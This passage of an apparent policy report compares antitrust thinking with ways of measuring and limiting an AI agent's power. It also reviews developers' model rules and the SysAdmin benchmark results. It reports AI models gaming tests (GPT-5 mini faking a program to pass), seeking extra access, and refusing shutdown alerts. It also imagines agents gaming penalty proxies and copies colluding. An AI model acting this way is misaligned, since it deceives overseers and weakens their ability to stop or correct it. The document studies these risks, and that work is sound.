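Even the measures of resources give different results for how much the agent has grown. If each client's account is one option, an increase from 500 clients to 6,000 raises Turner and colleagues' POWER only from 0.998 to 0.9998. Empowerment rises from about 9 bits to 12.6 if the agent can act on only one account at a time, but from 500 bits to 6,000 if it can freeze or release every account independently. A designer who cares about scale should therefore avoid POWER in this form.

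Influence is harder to interpret. Overseers may approve more requests after reading the agent's reports either because the reports are misleading or because the reports contain better evidence. The company would also have to check how the approved requests turned out.

Heitzig and Potham point out that AUP and relative reachability measure what an agent's actions foreclose from the agent's own perspective, not what people can do. A client could therefore lose its purchasing skills and become dependent on the agent without either measure changing. A planned outage would test dependence more directly. When TikTok went offline for half a day, economists learned where its users would go instead. The company could likewise switch off its agent for a week for 100 randomly chosen clients and record their extra costs. If those costs ran at $20,000 a year per client, the test would cost the clients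 about $38,000 in total. It would probably understate their dependence, since a café can put off some orders for a week but not for a year.

### How each count can mislead

An outcome measure would detect the agent's power only after somebody had used it. If a new owner bought the company in the fourth year and added $15,000 to every client's annual bill, the clients would stay, because leaving would cost each of them $20,000, and together they would lose $90 million a year. Under Overman and Bayati's method, three years of harmless purchases would have left the penalty at its weakest just before the takeover.

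Yet the clients have good reason to accept some risk. The agent saves each of them $8,000 a year compared with the original $100,000. At worst, the company could push a client's costs to $112,000, which is $12,000 more than it used to pay. If the probability of this happening in a given year is *p*, the client's expected gain is

8,000 × (1 − *p*) − 12,000 × *p*.

This is positive as long as *p* is below 40%. A designer who treated the full $20,000 of dependence as a loss would deprive clients of a service that most would sensibly choose. But *p* depends partly on who owns the company next year, which the agent's purchasing records don't show.

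A capacity measure can also penalize the agent for capacities its job requires, such as the authority to spend money when it buys for clients. One remedy is to count only access that the task doesn't require, such as permission to change a client's payroll. But buying for 6,000 clients requires payment details for all 6,000, so the agent's excess access would stay at zero while the spending it handled grew almost twelvefold. American antitrust law has a similar gap for a firm that becomes a monopoly by serving customers well.

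Counting power separately for each agent creates another gap. The company could replace its agent with 60 copies that serve 100 clients each. Each copy would handle $9.2 million a year, well below a limit of, say, $50 million. But suppliers would be no better off if all 60 copies demanded the same terms. Moshary and Slattery's study of car dealers suggests that small actors can gain power by coordinating. Copies of one model might coordinate more easily than car dealers because they have the same training and can receive the same instructions.

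Crane considers a related idea, in which a regulator makes a monopolist run separate internal units, each with an AI programmed to act as if it were competing with the others. Crane doubts this would work, because the AIs might learn to collude, and even if they didn't, economic power would stay inside the firm. Counting the copies together would be safer, but then the designer has to decide which agents to group. Grouping every agent built on the same model would penalize a café's purchasing agent for what a hospital's scheduling agent does.

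Finally, an agent can game any single proxy. If the penalty counted only stored passwords, the agent could persuade suppliers to ship goods automatically unless a client objected. It would then hold no passwords but have more control over what clients buy. AI models have already gamed software tests in a similar way. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) describes how GPT-5 mini, unable to build a database program, read the test file and made a fake program that gave the expected answers.

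Using several counts makes this kind of cheating harder but requires a way to weigh them against each other. A designer could avoid this by setting a separate ceiling for each count and requiring human review when the agent reaches any of them. The reviewers should not be the staff who rely on the agent's reports, because an agent with enough influence over them could get them to raise every other ceiling.

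### How AI systems differ from companies

Regulators cannot choose a company's motives, so antitrust law focuses on its conduct and its market. Designers do try to choose an AI system's aims, and if they could do this reliably, they would have less need to limit what the system can do. GPT-5 mini's fake program is a small example of why they can't yet rely on their control over its aims. For now, a prudent designer would limit the system's capacity as well as its aims, and could relax the limits on capacity if training became more reliable.

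A court may spend years on one merger, but the agent's purchases can't each be reviewed that way, so the penalty has to use information available at the time of each action, such as spending limits and permissions. This favours capacity measures with fixed limits over broad standards such as "fair competition", which need a judge to apply them. When measuring outcomes, designers have one advantage over courts because they can run experiments such as the planned outage, and so rely less on guesses about how clients would manage without the agent.

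An AI system also has no recognized right to petition the government, so the First Amendment objection to counting a company's lobbying doesn't protect the system itself. A designer can directly penalize its influence over overseers or officials. But the system's users do have a right to petition, and an agent penalized for all political influence might refuse to help a café owner write to the council about parking. The penalty should cover the influence an agent seeks over decisions about its own position, but not the help it gives users with their own politics.

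The last difference is that an AI system's seizure of power may be irreversible. In its constitution for its AI model Claude, Anthropic says that humanity need not get everything right but must "avoid irrecoverable mistakes". Under the error-cost formula for antitrust, the longer the harm would last, the lower the probability of harm needed to justify forbidding an action. Suppose the yearly harm from wrongly allowing an action equals the yearly benefit lost by wrongly forbidding it, and designers can correct a mistaken restriction within a year. If the harm from a mistaken permission would last 50 years, they should forbid the action when the probability of harm exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If clients could recover in two years by hiring buyers again, the threshold would be one third.

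The risk of permanent damage is thus a strong reason to limit a system's capacity early, but only if the system could plausibly cause such damage. Applying the 2% threshold to every purchasing agent would sacrifice much useful work to prevent losses that clients could recover from.

### The agent's power and its owner's power

The purchasing agent's position gives power to both the agent and the company that owns it, and a penalty on one's power may not affect the other's. The agent's power is what it could do against the company's wishes, while the company's power is what it could do if the agent obeyed every order.

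Suppose the company can shut the agent down within an hour and a spending cap holds the agent to its usual pace. If the agent went wrong, it could spend about $63,000 before the company stopped it. The company has 6,000 clients who would each lose $20,000 by leaving, or $120 million in total. A better off-switch would reduce the agent's power but would not reduce these clients' losses from leaving. Moving their passwords from the agent to a server that only the company controls could also improve the agent's score on AUP, because the agent could achieve less on its own, but the company would have just as much power over its clients as before.

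Heitzig and Potham's measure can capture some of the owner's power through what other people lose. The formula calculates a client's chance of achieving a goal by averaging over all the goals that others, including the owner, might have. Suppose a client can choose any of four goals and be sure of achieving it, so it has 2 bits of power. If one in ten of the owner's possible goals would lead it to cut the client off, the client's chance of achieving each goal falls to 0.9. With the usual exponent of 2, its power falls to log₂(4 × 0.9²), or about 1.7 bits, even if the owner never cuts anybody off.

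But the measure does not treat concentrated power as bad in itself. Under one of its axioms, adding an all-powerful person to the population leaves the total unchanged if everyone else keeps the same amount of power. A neo-Brandeisian would probably still object to that person's position, at least if nothing kept it in check.

Designers also have to decide whether the agent should limit its owner. An agent that protects clients by refusing orders has some power of its own, because it substitutes its judgment for the company's, while one that always obeys adds all of its abilities to the company's. A penalty on the agent's power alone favours obedience, which is reasonable if courts or regulators can restrain the owner. American antitrust law probably wouldn't restrain this company, since it attracted its clients with better prices.

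### What developers' written rules count

Two leading AI developers have published rules on how their models should behave, and both cover some kinds of power.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, revised in January 2026, addresses both the AI system's own power and its owner's. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that the revised version requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. Under the constitution, Claude should also not undermine legitimate human oversight, and should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

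The word "illegitimately" has much the same effect as antitrust's requirement of anticompetitive conduct. The purchasing company gained its position through good service, with its clients' consent. A model that followed this rule would have an obvious reason to refuse to deceive a regulator for the company, but much less reason to object to the company gaining another thousand clients.

*Model Release Notes* describes changes OpenAI made in September 2025 to its rules, the Model Spec. The changes limited a model to a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, as a consultant's contract would. This scope covers the actions the model may take, its subgoals and its costs. A new section, "No other objectives", also ruled out pursuing self-preservation, or gathering computing power, data or credentials, as additional goals. These rules deal mainly with resources and access.

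OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that models must actively support oversight, correction and attempts to shut them down, and must report signs that oversight has been compromised. They also must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action, a rule that would help with some cases of pooled power. An honest agent might still comply with all these rules even if its overseers had stopped checking its reports.

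Users' dependence comes closest to the value that OpenAI calls human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". A strict reading would require the purchasing agent to help clients keep their buying skills, perhaps by explaining how it chooses suppliers. OpenAI's more specific rule about reliance, added in October 2025, concerns people who become emotionally attached to a chatbot or isolated from others, so it would not help a garage that no longer knows how to order tyres.

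The Model Spec's rule on side effects, which asks models to minimize disruption and prefer reversible steps, now gives outsiders less protection against control over the rules they must follow. Mowshowitz notes that the October revision moved the side-effects rule from the highest level of authority, which nobody can override in a conversation, to a level that users can override. He regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. It matters in principle because side effects often fall on people other than the user. For example, a café that gains from the 60-day payment rule has little reason to object on behalf of its suppliers.

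The two companies differ on how far a model should judge its owner's purposes. OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It fears that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. This is a fair worry about private power, but if the model leaves such questions to the people who instruct it, someone else has to prevent those people from misusing the model.

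### What SysAdmin tests

Written rules describe intended behaviour, so designers also need tests of what models do. Azarm and colleagues tested seven models as administrators of an isolated Linux system. Each model worked through ten tasks in a row, such as creating a user account with limited rights, and could take up to 25 turns on each. The tasks did not require extra power but offered chances to take it. For example, a model setting up somebody else's account could give itself permanent administrator rights.

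The benchmark compares what a model takes with the minimum the task needs. It covers five kinds of behaviour: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying the environment and concealing actions. The researchers ran every model ten times under each of four conditions, with or without a threat of termination for poor results, and with or without a warning that people would check for shortcuts. This produced 2,800 attempted tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models tested, also judged all the records.

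The judge flagged power-seeking in 51 tasks, or 1.8%, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them. They checked only a sample of the other 2,749 tasks, found no missed cases and assumed there were none in the rest. When the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power, the judge detected it in every run. So the judge can recognize blatant cases but might miss subtle ones.

| Model | Power-seeking, after correction | Average score for resisting a change of goal |
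|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.029 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.340 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.295 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0 |

The last column is the most useful for deciding what to count. During some tasks, the researchers sent the model a security alert telling it to stop. The alert included a code mentioned in the model's original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The researchers recorded these refusals separately from the power-seeking rates, even though their definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight and resisting termination. Counting them would have made Claude Opus 4.6 look far worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

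There is a reasonable case for keeping the two apart. Claude Opus 4.6 thought somebody had stolen the code and was impersonating the operator. The alert did arrive as an ordinary user message, because the researchers could not send a system message mid-conversation. An agent that stopped for anyone with the right code would be easy to sabotage. But operators who urgently need to stop an agent will care less about why it refuses, so they should count such refusals and also give the agent a way to verify that an order is genuine.

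Motive also complicates the other column. Gemini 2.5 Pro's high rate came partly from confusion, because it could see the names of later tasks and sometimes started on them without instructions, guessing what they required. A test of intentions would classify this as a mistake, but a capacity measure would still count any access the model gained.

Power-seeking was also more common on harder tasks, with a rate of 8.7% on tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% on tasks that took five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast had the lowest rate largely because it gave up early, so a low score can reflect a lack of persistence. These results may not apply to newer models that work for much longer.

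The purchasing agent could get a perfect score on SysAdmin because it needs all of its access, hides nothing and stays within its task. None of the five categories covers control over suppliers or dependence among users, and ten short tasks would not give anyone time to become dependent. Azarm and colleagues recommend tests that last days or weeks, in which an agent could accumulate control over an environment. To cover dependence as well, a test would need to simulate clients and check how well they managed once the agent was gone.

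### Whether antitrust's assumptions survive advanced AI

Crane argues that antitrust law rests on four assumptions and that AI, together with other new technologies, will probably undermine all of them over years or decades:

- Competitive markets are the best source of information about what people want and which producers are efficient. AI systems may learn this directly. Disney has already used cameras to record the facial expressions of test audiences and predict which films would succeed.
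- Competition gives firms the incentive to serve customers well. Designers can give an AI system its instructions directly.
- An economy does not have to consist of a few giant firms. AI may get so much cheaper and better with scale that it does.
- Courts can detect and stop anticompetitive conduct. AI systems may achieve the same results without any recognizable agreement or act of exclusion.

Crane expects merger control to last longest, because companies must still notify the government before they combine. But firms that can grow without limit don't need to merge, as the purchasing company shows.

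The evidence for the third prediction is mixed so far. Akimitsu found much less concentration among AI developers than among the suppliers of their physical inputs, and Crane's argument about the scalability of software applies least to those suppliers.

Crane proposes replacing antitrust with regulation of what AI systems aim for. A regulator might tell a dominant firm's AI to create as much total surplus as possible and then divide it among shareholders, workers and customers by a set formula. Crane compares this to a European Union rule that can excuse a restrictive agreement if it brings economic progress and consumers get a fair share of the benefit.

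The proposal depends on the claim that an AI system's purposes are "perfectly clear" to anyone who can see its objective function, while its methods are obscure. One of Crane's own examples casts doubt on this. Pricing algorithms that learn only from the prices they have actually charged tend to settle on monopoly prices, while those that also learn from what other prices would have earned tend to settle on competitive ones. A regulator who read only the algorithms' stated goal could miss this difference in how they learn. Models like those in SysAdmin are even harder to interpret, since they can cheat when plainly instructed to complete a task. A regulator would have to test the system's behaviour as well as inspect its objective.

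Even a system that faithfully followed Crane's formula might not reduce the company's power. The company could share the large surplus its purchasing agent creates generously with clients, suppliers and staff, but each client would still lose $20,000 by leaving, and the agent would still set terms for 900 suppliers. Crane would keep some protections from older utility regulation, including universal access and a ban on discrimination, and these would stop the company from cutting off a client who criticized it. Crane also wants democratic oversight of the objective. But if the public wanted clients to be less dependent, the regulator would have to add dependence to the formula and decide how much surplus to give up to reduce it.
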